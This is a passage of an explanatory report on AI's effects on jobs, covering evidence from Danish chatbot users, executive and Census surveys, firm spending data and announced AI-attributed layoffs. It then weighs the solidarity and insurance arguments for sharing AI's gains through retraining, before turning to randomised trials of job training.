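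Comparing firms is difficult because they choose whether to adopt AI. A growing software company is more likely to buy it than a struggling print shop, and would probably have hired more people anyway. Researchers therefore use difference-in-differences again, and check that adopters and non-adopters were following similar trends before AI arrived. Even then, one firm's use of AI can affect jobs at another. If an adopter takes customers from a rival and the rival lays people off, the comparison makes AI look good for jobs.

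### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

The most thorough comparison comes from Denmark, where firms can hire and fire about as cheaply as in the United States. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, office clerks, customer support staff and teachers. The survey went to 115,000 people in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 completed it each time. The 2024 responses cover 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard matched the responses to official records of monthly earnings, hours and occupations up to December 2024.

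About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and 6% banned them. Employers that encouraged chatbots were slightly younger and more productive than the rest, but such differences explained 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. This makes comparisons between employers that did and didn't encourage chatbots more believable, though they may still differ in unrecorded ways, such as the quality of their managers.

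Compared with similar people who neither used chatbots nor had an employer who encouraged it, chatbot users earned about 9% more if their employers encouraged use and 4% more if not. But earlier records show that both groups of users already earned more before ChatGPT was released, and the gaps didn't change afterward. Two years after the release, Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an average effect on users' earnings or hours of more than 2% in either direction. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or said they saved over an hour a day. They also found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

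Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't change their total hours relative to other workplaces, to within 2%. Nor did they employ a noticeably smaller share of early-career workers, and the estimate rules out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, they could account for a national fall of at most 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, from a share of around 8%. So at least three quarters of the decline must have some other cause, unless firms that had not adopted AI stopped hiring juniors because they expected to adopt it.

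The 2% limit is large compared with the time the chatbots saved. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average saving at 3% of working time, so a 2% fall in hours would be two thirds of it. The difference in time saved between the two kinds of workplace was probably even smaller than 3%, because many people use chatbots without any encouragement. The study therefore shows that chatbots had no large effect on hours, but it can't rule out that employers turned some of the small saving into less work for people.

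### New tasks and new occupations

Most Danish chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Roughly 17% of users whose employers promoted chatbots had taken on tasks that did not exist before, compared with about 8% of those whose employers did nothing to promote them. About a quarter of the new AI-related work was fitting the tools into the workplace, and about a third was checking the output or making sure its use followed the rules.

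Humlum and Vestergaard take this as support for the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks restore demand for labour. That interpretation is generous for some of the tasks. Many teachers reported that they now have to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of AI. This work doesn't increase the amount of teaching or the teachers' pay.

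The one clear change in the official records was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation since ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, the difference in hours worked in their latest occupation was about 4% of a full-time job. The link was strongest for people moving into IT support and, less clearly, office work. It was absent in teaching and accountancy, which require years of formal education. Users who switched tended to move into better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes.

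If chatbots helped people make these moves, they did part of what retraining is supposed to do, at least for jobs that don't require a licence or degree. But Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that changing occupation may instead have led people to use chatbots. Somebody new to IT support has more questions to ask a chatbot than a colleague of ten years. The 12-point figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the comparison group includes everybody who stayed in the same job. People often change occupation because the new one pays more, although only 3 of the 12 points came from the higher usual pay of the new occupations. A comparison with switchers who didn't use chatbots would be more informative.

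The records end in December 2024, so they miss almost everything AI agents have done. The survey covered chatbots, which answer a worker's questions, and coding agents such as Claude Code came out only in 2025. In the United States, the gap in young workers' employment kept widening until at least June 2026. Danish employers mostly renegotiate pay once a year, so they had only a couple of chances to adjust it in two years. The study is good evidence that the first wave of chatbots had little effect on pay and employment, but it provides little evidence about what firms do once the software can complete the work.

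### What executives report and expect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British executives expected a fall of 1.4% and American executives 1.2%, while those in Germany and Australia expected smaller effects. American employees, by contrast, expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

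The executives didn't give exact figures. They chose between five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues assigned a number to each. A fall of less than 5% counted as 2.5%, and any larger fall counted as 7.5%. About 18% of firms chose the first answer and 8% the second, which gives

0.18 × 2.5% + 0.08 × 7.5% = 1.05%.

Counting the firms that expected AI to add jobs lowers this figure to about 0.7%. The method treats an expected loss of half the workforce the same as an expected loss of 6%. If the 8% of firms in the last group lost 20% of their jobs on average, the overall fall would be about 1.7%. The survey also can't include firms that don't exist yet, which may create jobs with AI's help.

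Some of the British executives who expected cuts also said how they would make them. About two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more people leaving.

The US Census Bureau asked a nationally representative sample of firms similar questions in the same months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function, compared with 78% of American firms in the executive survey. The Census sample includes many more very small businesses, and the answers also depend on how a survey words its questions and who in the firm replies. Only 2% of firms in the Census survey reported that AI had reduced their employment.

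In the Census results, firms that used AI in more of their functions, or invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report job losses. Once the researchers accounted for this, how widely workers used AI for their own tasks made no difference to reported job losses. This might explain the Danish result, since a clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot hasn't changed how the firm processes claims. But the Census figures are correlations, and a firm that reorganises may be cutting jobs for several reasons.

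### Do heavy users of AI hire more?

Data on firms' actual spending suggest the opposite. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches payments made through Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills, to staff numbers that Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. The sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. The study counts a firm as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months.

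Among the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, headcount was about 10% higher over the two years after adoption than it would otherwise have been, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other adopters showed no significant change. Because adopters were already growing faster, Kharazian and colleagues compared them with firms that adopted AI later and spent about as heavily on it.

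This helps, but probably not enough. The heavy spenders had only 27 employees on average, and almost two thirds were in information, finance or professional services. Their headcount had already diverged from the comparison group's in three of the eleven months checked before adoption. Eighteen months after adoption, the estimated gain in headcount was about 32%, or eight or nine extra people at an average firm in this group. Yet these firms initially spent only about $34 per employee a month on AI, or roughly $900 per firm. It seems unlikely that this spending created that many jobs, even if it grew later. More likely, start-ups raised money from investors and then both bought AI and hired people. About a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of other firms.

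All three economists also work for the two companies that supplied the data. Chen and Stratton, who used different records to follow 718 firms, found no significant effect on employment. The spending data are still evidence against the claim that any firm that uses AI heavily soon starts shrinking, since many don't.

### The job cuts that employers blame on AI

Employers often name AI as a reason for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, tracks the job cuts American employers announce and the reasons they give. In November 2026 employers cited AI for 20,992 cuts, or 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The table compares the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026, with totals from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

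| Announced US job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |

The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose from 5% to 21%, partly because cuts attributed to other causes fell by half. If the total had stayed at last year's level, AI's share would be 12%. The fall in the total also offers little reassurance about AI, because more than half of it came from government, which announced roughly 300,000 cuts in the same months of 2025 and fewer than 24,000 this year.

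Ordinary layoffs far outnumber those attributed to AI. In recent years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually counted between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and dismissals a month. If every AI-related cut announced in November had taken effect at once, they would have equaled 1.0% to 1.4% of a normal month's total. Most layoffs never appear in Challenger's count, because small employers rarely announce them. AI may have caused some of those too, but nobody has counted how many.

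The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Most of this variation comes from a few large companies' announcements rather than changes in what AI can do. In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, partly because of AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, up from 2,304 a year earlier, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts than any other state.

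### Is AI the real reason?

Challenger doesn't check the reasons employers give, and there are grounds for doubting them. A chief executive who says AI has made the firm more efficient may please investors, and doesn't have to admit hiring too many people. Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave AI as a rationale for laying off 40% of the staff, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. SIEPR thinks AI has probably caused some narrow layoffs, but that other firms are cutting jobs to reverse their pandemic hiring or free up cash to invest in AI.

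One way to judge whether AI caused a firm's job cuts is to ask which work it has taken over. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini of the labour market research firm Lightcast says the data don't show AI replacing workers en masse. The article adds that a plan that doesn't specify which work it redesigns looks much like ordinary cost-cutting. An insurer that says software now handles half its simple claims gives outsiders something to check, unlike a firm that cuts every department by 10% "because of AI". They can see, for example, whether the insurer later advertises for claims handlers.

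Firms can also understate AI's role. A company that lets a team shrink as people leave makes no announcement, so those jobs are not counted. Human resources executives told SIEPR's sources that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs, which fits what the British executives expect. The count of 142,393 could therefore be too high as a measure of layoffs caused by AI, but too low as a measure of all the jobs firms have stopped filling because of it.

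Job cuts that pay for AI are hard to classify. If a firm dismisses 100 people to buy computing power, and no machine does their old work, AI has not displaced them in the usual sense. But they lost their jobs so that the firm could invest in AI, and they need new jobs as much as anyone whose work the software took over.

### From an announced cut to a lost job

An announcement is a plan, and firms can change or carry out a plan slowly. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees says it will cut 200 jobs by 2030. If about 50 people leave every year anyway, it can reach its target in four years without laying anyone off. If it also hires 60 engineers to run the new systems, the net loss is 140 jobs. Challenger's count would show 200 cuts in the month of the announcement. (The firm is invented, but Procter & Gamble's plan has a similar timetable.)

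The net loss across the whole economy also depends on jobs created at other firms. The official fall of 6,000 jobs in November is a net figure covering all hiring and all departures, so it can't confirm or refute the 75,321 cuts that employers announced that month.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. They also estimated that, since 2022, construction work connected with data centres had grown by 319,000 jobs more than the general trend in construction. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs leave out hiring freezes and the construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend. Goldman's model estimated that, as of June, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries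 it affects, which over a year would be less than 0.1% of American employment.

The gains and losses also go to different people. A laid-off insurance clerk would need years of training to become an electrician, and the data centre may already be built by then.

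## The solidarity argument for sharing AI's gains with vulnerable workers

When an insurer replaces a claims clerk with software, the insurer's owners and perhaps its customers gain, while the clerk bears most of the loss. Nobody who gained has to pay her anything. The solidarity argument holds that people who gain from AI owe a share of their gains to those who lose from it. Supporters often go straight from this claim to recommending retraining, but how to share the gains is a separate question from whether to share them.

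### What solidarity means

Prainsack and Buyx (2018), in *The value of work*, define solidarity as the practice of accepting burdens to help others whom one sees as similar to oneself in some relevant way. The similarity may be as trivial as having missed the same flight or as serious as having the same illness. People can also turn solidarity into law, as with progressive taxes and universal health insurance.

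Solidarity is different from charity, because a donor doesn't need to feel any connection with the people she helps. It is also different from equality, which is about how much people have compared with one another. A tax-funded scheme that helps a laid-off programmer with $200,000 in savings may be an act of solidarity, but it could make the country less equal if cleaners' taxes help fund it.

Insurance is harder to separate from solidarity. A driver buys car insurance because she wants to be paid if she crashes, whatever she thinks of other drivers. Prainsack and Buyx don't count help as solidarity if people give it only or mainly to get something back. But they also think that public schemes such as unemployment benefits are more stable when the people who pay in can expect help themselves if they need it. Such schemes therefore usually rely on both solidarity and self-interest.

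Solidarity can also mean the bond between people who work together. In *AI Agents and Solidarity at Work*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Juri Viehoff imagines an engineer who keeps her job and her pay while AI agents gradually replace all her colleagues. She has nobody to share a success with, and nobody to organise with if the company treats her badly. Sharing AI's gains would not make up for this, since she has lost no income. If AI makes it harder for workers to organise, they will also find it harder to win a share of the gains.

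Prainsack and Buyx worry that job losses could weaken solidarity. Many people already see the unemployed as freeloaders. If AI puts many more out of work, those who still have jobs may stop seeing them as similar to themselves, and become less willing to support them just as more people need it. The definition of solidarity therefore can't justify sharing AI's gains on its own, because it describes when people help each other and doesn't show that a shareholder who feels no connection with a laid-off clerk ought to help her.

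### Luengo-Oroz's proposal

The best-known call to build solidarity into AI is a one-page letter by Miguel Luengo-Oroz of UN Global Pulse, a United Nations data initiative. In *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, Luengo-Oroz (2019) notes that only 6 of 84 sets of AI guidelines mentioned solidarity, though it appears in more than 30% of the world's constitutions. He argues that societies should share both the prosperity AI creates and the burdens it imposes, and that developers should assess an AI system's long-term effects before they build and release it. He wants AI to leave nobody behind and make no group of people irrelevant.

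One of the letter's suggestions is a royalty. Doctors who teach a model to diagnose a disease would receive a payment each time someone uses it for a diagnosis, and writers would receive one when a model trained on their text produces an article. Luengo-Oroz also mentions AI models that anyone can use for free and a tax on robots or automation, but does not mention retraining.

Royalties would suit the top customer support workers whose chats trained their company's AI tool, but they would do nothing for an applicant the company no longer needs to hire, because she never supplied any data. Solidarity is supposed to help people because of what they have lost, and only some of those people contributed anything that would earn them a royalty.

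### The argument step by step

Luengo-Oroz states a principle and doesn't argue for it at length. A fuller version of the argument might run as follows:

1. AI yields gains.
2. Some workers bear large losses, while the gains are spread among other people.
3. These workers don't deserve their losses and can't easily insure against them privately.
4. People who gain from a shared arrangement owe support to those it harms.
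5. So people who gain from AI owe support to the workers it harms.
6. Training is a fitting form of support.
7. So people who gain from AI should help pay to train those workers.

The experiments with AI tools leave little doubt that AI yields gains in some jobs, such as customer support. The other claims are more open to dispute. Someone could accept that people who gain from AI owe displaced workers support and still think courses are a poor way to provide it.

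### How much displaced workers lose

Most research suggests that many laid-off workers don't soon find other jobs that pay as well. If they did, there would be little loss for anybody to share. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) matched workers' earnings histories to information about their employers. They found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms lost an average of 25% of their earnings a year over the long term. For somebody on $50,000, that is $12,500 a year. As they explain in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (1993), economists already knew that such workers lost pay while they searched for work, but knew much less about how far their pay fell in their new jobs.

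These workers had been with their employers for years, so 25% is probably too high for the typical person who loses a job. But later research also finds lasting losses. People who lost jobs in Washington State during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis still earned 16% less after five years than workers who had kept theirs. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, trace the losses mainly to hourly wages, which dropped at once and recovered slowly. Only 17% of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid more than others. Helping people find any job quickly would therefore leave much of the earnings loss in place.

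Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills employers ask for had changed in each occupation. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job may find that bookkeeping vacancies now require software she has never used, and so take a lower-paid job where her old skills are still enough. In a summary with the same title, Braxton and Taska suggest that encouraging people to retrain while unemployed may be part of the best policy. This inference is reasonable, though showing that workers lack a skill doesn't prove that a course can teach it.

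According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, because their workplace closed or moved, there wasn't enough work, or their employer abolished their position. By January 2026, 66% had new jobs, about the same as in the previous survey. But among those who moved from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62%. The survey doesn't record whether AI played a part. The 62% figure covers people displaced from 2021 to 2023, when employers were hiring eagerly after the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway.

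In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the same survey to look for an effect of AI among more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs since 2016. Those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Workers aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer to return to full-time work, and younger workers about three weeks longer.

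Mei calls these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier technologies. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Mei and Jessica Rindels had studied four decades of job losses caused by technology and found that recovery could take most of a decade. Over ten years, younger, graduate and urban workers lost about half as much as other displaced workers.

It is too early to say that AI leaves the same scar. The survey took place in January 2026, so it covers at most about a year after a job loss in 2025. Goldman also classed workers by occupation, without evidence that AI had caused any particular job loss. A programmer dismissed because her employer lost a big client counts as displaced from an exposed job. And the survey leaves out young people who never found a job, since they had none to lose.

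Findings on age also differ. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses depended only slightly on age, while Goldman found that younger workers recover much better. One possible reason is that Jacobson and colleagues studied only people with long service. A 30-year-old who has spent eight years at one firm may have as much to lose as an older colleague, but most 30-year-olds haven't been at one firm that long.

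### Who is least able to adapt

The people most exposed to AI are often well paid, which makes them an odd group to call vulnerable. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore measure how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, separately from how exposed they are. Their index of adaptive capacity covers 356 occupations, which employ about 96% of American workers. It combines four things:

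- savings that people could spend quickly, after subtracting debts such as credit cards
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations
- how dense the job market is where these workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

For skills, the measure gives more weight to occupations that are large or growing:

T = sum of E × s × (1 + g) ÷ sum of E × (1 + g),

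where E is the number of people in a possible new occupation, s is how similar its skills are to the worker's current ones, and g is its expected growth over ten years. Suppose a clerk could move to only two occupations, with 100,000 workers each. One has a similarity of 0.9 but will shrink by 20%, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 but will grow by 20%. Her score is (72,000 + 60,000) ÷ 200,000, or 0.66. Without the adjustment for growth it would be 0.70, because the jobs that suit her best are the ones that are disappearing.

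Manning and Aguirre then convert each of the four measures to standard deviations from the average and take the mean. If an occupation scores −1.0 for savings, −0.5 for skills, +0.2 for density and −0.9 for age, its mean is −0.55. Finally, they rank the occupations by this mean. A final score of 0.20 means a fifth of workers are in occupations with less capacity to adapt.

Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million have above-median capacity on this index. But 6.1 million, mostly clerical workers, are in the quarter with the least capacity. The table shows how different two equally exposed occupations can be.

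| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 0.59 | 0.14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 0.62 | 0.23 | 831,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.82 | 0.29 | 53,000 |
| Receptionists | 0.58 | 0.30 | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 0.50 | 0.99 | 341,000 |
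| Marketing managers | 0.60 | 1.00 | 385,000 |

General secretaries and office clerks make up more than two thirds of the 6.1 million vulnerable workers. Receptionists and translators just miss the cut-off of 0.25. Raising it to 0.30 would add about 1.3 million people, so the total is a rough estimate. The vulnerable workers are spread across the country. Their share is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. But it is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine tenths of urban areas, so a programme aimed at a few cities would miss most of these workers.

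The index gives its four parts equal weight, which Manning and Aguirre chose for simplicity. It also describes occupations rather than individual workers, and one secretary may have far more savings than another. It does not predict who will lose a job. The official survey provides a partial check, and the result is less alarming than the index might suggest. By January 2026, 69% of people displaced from sales and office jobs had found work, compared with 65% of displaced managers and professionals. The difference is not statistically significant, so sales and office workers seem to find new jobs about as often as managers and professionals do. They may still lose more pay, or suffer more while they search because they have less to live on.

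Vulnerability could also spread to workers in jobs with little exposure to AI. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care. If enough of them did, they could make life harder for the people who already work there.

### Why workers can't easily insure themselves

It would be harsh to blame a student who chose to become a translator in 2015 for not foreseeing AI, since even experts couldn't reliably predict its effects on jobs. Within three years of the original exposure ratings, new ratings by Mouchel and colleagues made court reporters look much safer and paralegals less so. Calling a worker's loss undeserved doesn't imply that anybody behaved badly, and the insurer may have been quite right to buy the software.

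Workers might want to buy insurance against losing their jobs to AI, but a private insurer would have trouble selling it. People who suspect their jobs are at risk would be the first to buy, which would push up the price for everyone else. Many claims could also arrive at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace about one worker in 11 and finds that firms have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns.

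Suppose an insurance policy pays $20,000 to any customer AI displaces, and one customer in 11 will claim over ten years. If the claims are spread evenly, a premium of about $182 a year covers them, ignoring interest and running costs. If all the claims come in the third year because of a recession, the insurer has collected about $545 per customer but owes about $1,818. A government can borrow to cover that gap much more easily than an insurer can, which is one reason unemployment insurance is usually public.

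### Do the people who gain owe anything?

So far, this shows that some workers suffer badly through no fault of their own, but not who should pay. Supporters of the solidarity argument can say that AI's gains depend on shared rules. The law lets most American employers replace staff with software at any time and keep the savings. A country could instead require employers to compensate workers before replacing them. Those who benefit from the present rule leave its costs to others, so it seems fair that they give something back.

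Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), holding that you can't put people in debt by giving them benefits they never asked for. This is a good objection to charging someone whose phone bill fell slightly because the phone company uses a chatbot. It is a weaker objection to charging the company, which sought the savings and got them by dismissing people. If the duty to share rests on having gained, it therefore falls mainly on firms that adopt AI, their owners, and the companies that sell it.

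Catholic social teaching, which includes Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), supports a similar duty without relying on a debt. In *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), John Paul II described solidarity as a lasting commitment to the common good, because everybody is responsible for everybody. His earlier encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981) puts labour before capital and derives unemployment benefits from the principle that the world's goods are for everyone to use. It also treats work as part of human dignity. On that view, a cheque can't fully replace a job, which favours training over money alone.

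### Parr's insurance argument

Many citizens don't share that view of work, and some would be happy never to work again. This is a problem for any government that wants to justify retraining by saying that work is good for people. Tom Parr thinks a government should justify its laws with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance* (2022), he therefore tries to justify retraining without claiming that a life with a job is better than one without.

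Parr first considers John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. But a job provides several goods, including income and a position of responsibility, and the principle doesn't specify how much responsibility is worth in dollars. So if a government can afford either more retraining or higher unemployment benefits, the principle doesn't determine which would help the worst-off more.

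Parr's alternative builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Instead of deciding what is good for people, we ask what insurance they would have bought in a fair market. Such a market has four conditions:

- Everybody has the same amount of money to spend on insurance.
- Insurers offer everybody the same policies on the same terms.
- People know the average risk but not their own.
- Buyers and insurers know almost everything about what each policy costs and does.

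No such market exists, and a government can't find out what each citizen would have bought in it. But it can estimate what coverage people would typically have chosen, provide it, and collect the premium through taxes.

Since most people work mainly for money, they would buy insurance that pays an income. But nearly everybody also values other things about work, such as colleagues, getting good at something, or social standing. Benefits don't replace these, so Parr expects most people to buy help with getting a new job as well. That means retraining, and economic policies that create jobs to retrain for. The government can justify this help on the grounds that most of its citizens value work, without itself claiming that work is valuable.

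This argument also avoids the dispute over what people who gain from AI owe. People pay the premium because they would have agreed to it before they knew whether AI would make them richer or poorer. The argument is therefore more robust than one based on debt, but it is no longer quite an argument from solidarity as Prainsack and Buyx define it, because people would buy the cover to protect themselves.

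The fourth condition matters a great deal for training. Suppose that one worker in 11 will lose $12,500 a year. Insurance that replaced all of that would cost each person about $1,136 a year. Adding a $10,000 course for those who lose their jobs would cost each person a single extra payment of about $909. If the course raises a displaced worker's pay by $2,500 a year, it recovers its cost in four years, and many people would want it. If it neither raises her pay nor helps her find a job, well-informed buyers would turn it down. Parr's argument therefore supports only retraining that works, and it doesn't show whether any actual programme does.

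Parr also assumed in 2022 that automation would mostly affect people with low or medium skills, so the scheme would move money from the highly skilled to everybody else. This is less certain now because AI exposure is highest among better-paid workers. If programmers lose their jobs and electricians don't, some of the money would go the other way. The clerks in Manning and Aguirre's table fit Parr's concern better.

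### Objections to the argument

People also lose jobs when cheaper imports close a factory or a hat shop shuts because hats have gone out of fashion, so it seems unfair to help only those displaced by AI. Parr accepts this and would welcome applying the insurance argument to other causes of unemployment. That seems right, but it would make the policy much larger. Employers cited AI for about 142,000 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, by Challenger's count, while the official survey found that about 2.5 million Americans a year were displaced for all reasons in 2023–25. AI's gains may help pay for a programme, but there is little moral reason to reserve it for people displaced by AI.

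In practice, there may not be much to share. Klinova and Bell, in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, point out that much automation is "so-so" and hardly raises productivity. If a clerk who costs her employer $40,000 a year is replaced by software and her next job pays 25% less, she loses $10,000 a year. If the software costs $10,000 a year, the employer saves $30,000, enough to cover her loss three times over. If it costs $38,000, the employer saves only $2,000, which would cover a fifth of her loss.

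In that second case, the argument from gains mostly fails, although Luengo-Oroz's demand to share the burdens still applies. Klinova and Bell would rather prevent such losses. They want regulators to encourage products that make workers more productive, and to make AI companies measure and publish how many jobs their products create and eliminate. They are also sceptical of retraining, because they think technology removes tasks faster than it creates new ones.

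The gains may also end up in another country. Most of the support workers in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond were in the Philippines, while the software company was American. If AI replaced those workers, the Philippine government would have to pay for their retraining but could not easily tax the company's profits. Luengo-Oroz calls for a global safety net, which would solve the problem in principle, but doesn't explain in the letter who would fund it. To fund a national scheme, a government can at least tax the local firms that save money by using foreign AI.

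The job cuts that employers blame on AI show that nobody can reliably tell which workers it has displaced. A scheme that paid only people who could prove that AI took their job would therefore fail, but the problem hardly matters for one that helps anybody who loses a job, and Parr expects governments to rely on statistics about groups anyway. It is also difficult to identify who should pay. If nobody can trace how much each firm gained from AI, the money will probably come from general taxes, and people who gained nothing will pay some of it.

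Uncertainty about how many jobs AI will eliminate is a poor reason to wait, as Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues. The argument is more convincing for help that people need after any job loss than for courses designed around a forecast.

Sharing the gains could also slow useful change, depending on how the government raises the money. A tax of $3,000 on each automated job would stop an employer who saves $2,000 by replacing a clerk, but not one who saves $30,000. That might be a good result, since replacing a clerk to save $2,000 does the clerk more harm than it does the employer good. Real taxes are much less precise, because tax officials can't see how much each piece of software saves or whether it replaced anybody. Parr thinks most people would oppose slowing automation unless it became far faster than it was in 2022, because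 they would lose the cheaper goods and easier work that machines bring. General taxes wouldn't discourage AI in particular, but they would weaken the link between those who gain and those who pay.

Finally, displaced workers might prefer cash. Parr replies that money can't replace everything people get from work, but this is a prediction about what most people would choose. A 62-year-old secretary who wants to retire early would probably rather have the $10,000 than the course. Parr suspects that a basic income would be popular too, partly because people could spend it on retraining.

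### From a duty to share to a choice of means

Writers who agree that society should share AI's gains disagree about how to do it. Prainsack and Buyx doubt that new jobs are enough, since many people with jobs already earn too little to live on. They would have a public body of experts and citizens judge how valuable different kinds of work are to society, and would base pay on that judgment. Someone who cares for a sick relative would receive a wage, and so would a part-time barista for the hours she spends helping children learn to read. As an alternative, they consider a basic income that treats everybody as a contributor.

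Retraining is a fitting way to share the gains if a worker has lost pay because she lacks a skill, a course can teach her that skill, and an employer nearby will then hire her. Braxton and Taska's results suggest that workers commonly lose pay for this reason. Whether a course can teach the skill and a nearby employer will then hire her depends on the programme and the place. Training also suits a 35-year-old office clerk, who might use a new skill for 30 years, much better than a colleague close to retirement. A government could owe both the same amount of support and still have good reason to offer the clerk a course and the older colleague money.

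## Randomised trials of job training

American policymakers have long asked whether training can teach displaced workers skills that employers will pay for. In 1962 Congress created the country's first large training programme since the Depression, for workers who had lost their jobs to automation. But the expected job losses "failed to materialize", according to *Employment and Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2016), and the programme soon served mostly poor people. Most American trials since then have also enrolled people on low incomes. These trials are the best evidence on what training achieves, but they rarely cover the office workers whom AI might displace.

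### Why a lottery is needed

People often sign up for training just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low. Economists call this fall in earnings Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in a 1978 study of the 1962 programme. Many of these people would soon have found work anyway. The invented figures below show how the dip can mislead.

| Average earnings | Two years before | Year of enrolment | Year after |
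|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | $40,000 | $18,000 | $31,000 |
| Similar people who didn't train | $40,000 | $18,000 | $30,000 |
| People who kept their jobs | $40,000 | $40,000 | $41,000 |

The trainees' earnings rise by $13,000 after the course, but similar people gain $12,000 without it, so the course adds only $1,000 a year. A researcher with no data on similar people might compare the trainees with people who kept their jobs. The difference-in-differences estimate of the course's effect would then be +$12,000 if earnings changes were measured from the year of enrolment, but −$10,000 if they were measured from two years before enrolment.

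A better comparison group reduces the error. Heckman and Smith, in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that enrolment depends more on whether people have recently lost or started looking for work than on their past earnings. Accounting for this removed much of the error. But records don't show whether somebody has decided to "get serious about life", which Barnow and Smith give as one reason for enrolling. Such people might have earned more even without the course. A lottery deals with this by putting equally determined people in both groups. Records of the current public programme have no such control group, and Jacobs and Canedy suspect that some of the wage gains in them are a recovery that would have happened anyway.

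Trials have a complication of their own. The lottery decides who is offered a place, but some winners never start the course and some losers find another one. Researchers usually compare everybody who got the offer with everybody who didn't, so

difference in average earnings = gain per extra person trained × difference in the share trained.

If the control group can easily train elsewhere, the difference in earnings will be small even when the training is good.

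### Two trials of general public training

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid for three to four months of training and other help for poor adults and young people, at an average cost of about $2,400 per person. Its trial included over 20,000 people who applied between 1987 and 1989 in 16 areas, which the researchers did not choose at random. The control group could not use the programme for 18 months, but many of its members got some training elsewhere. GAO's *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, used official earnings records to follow both groups for five years.

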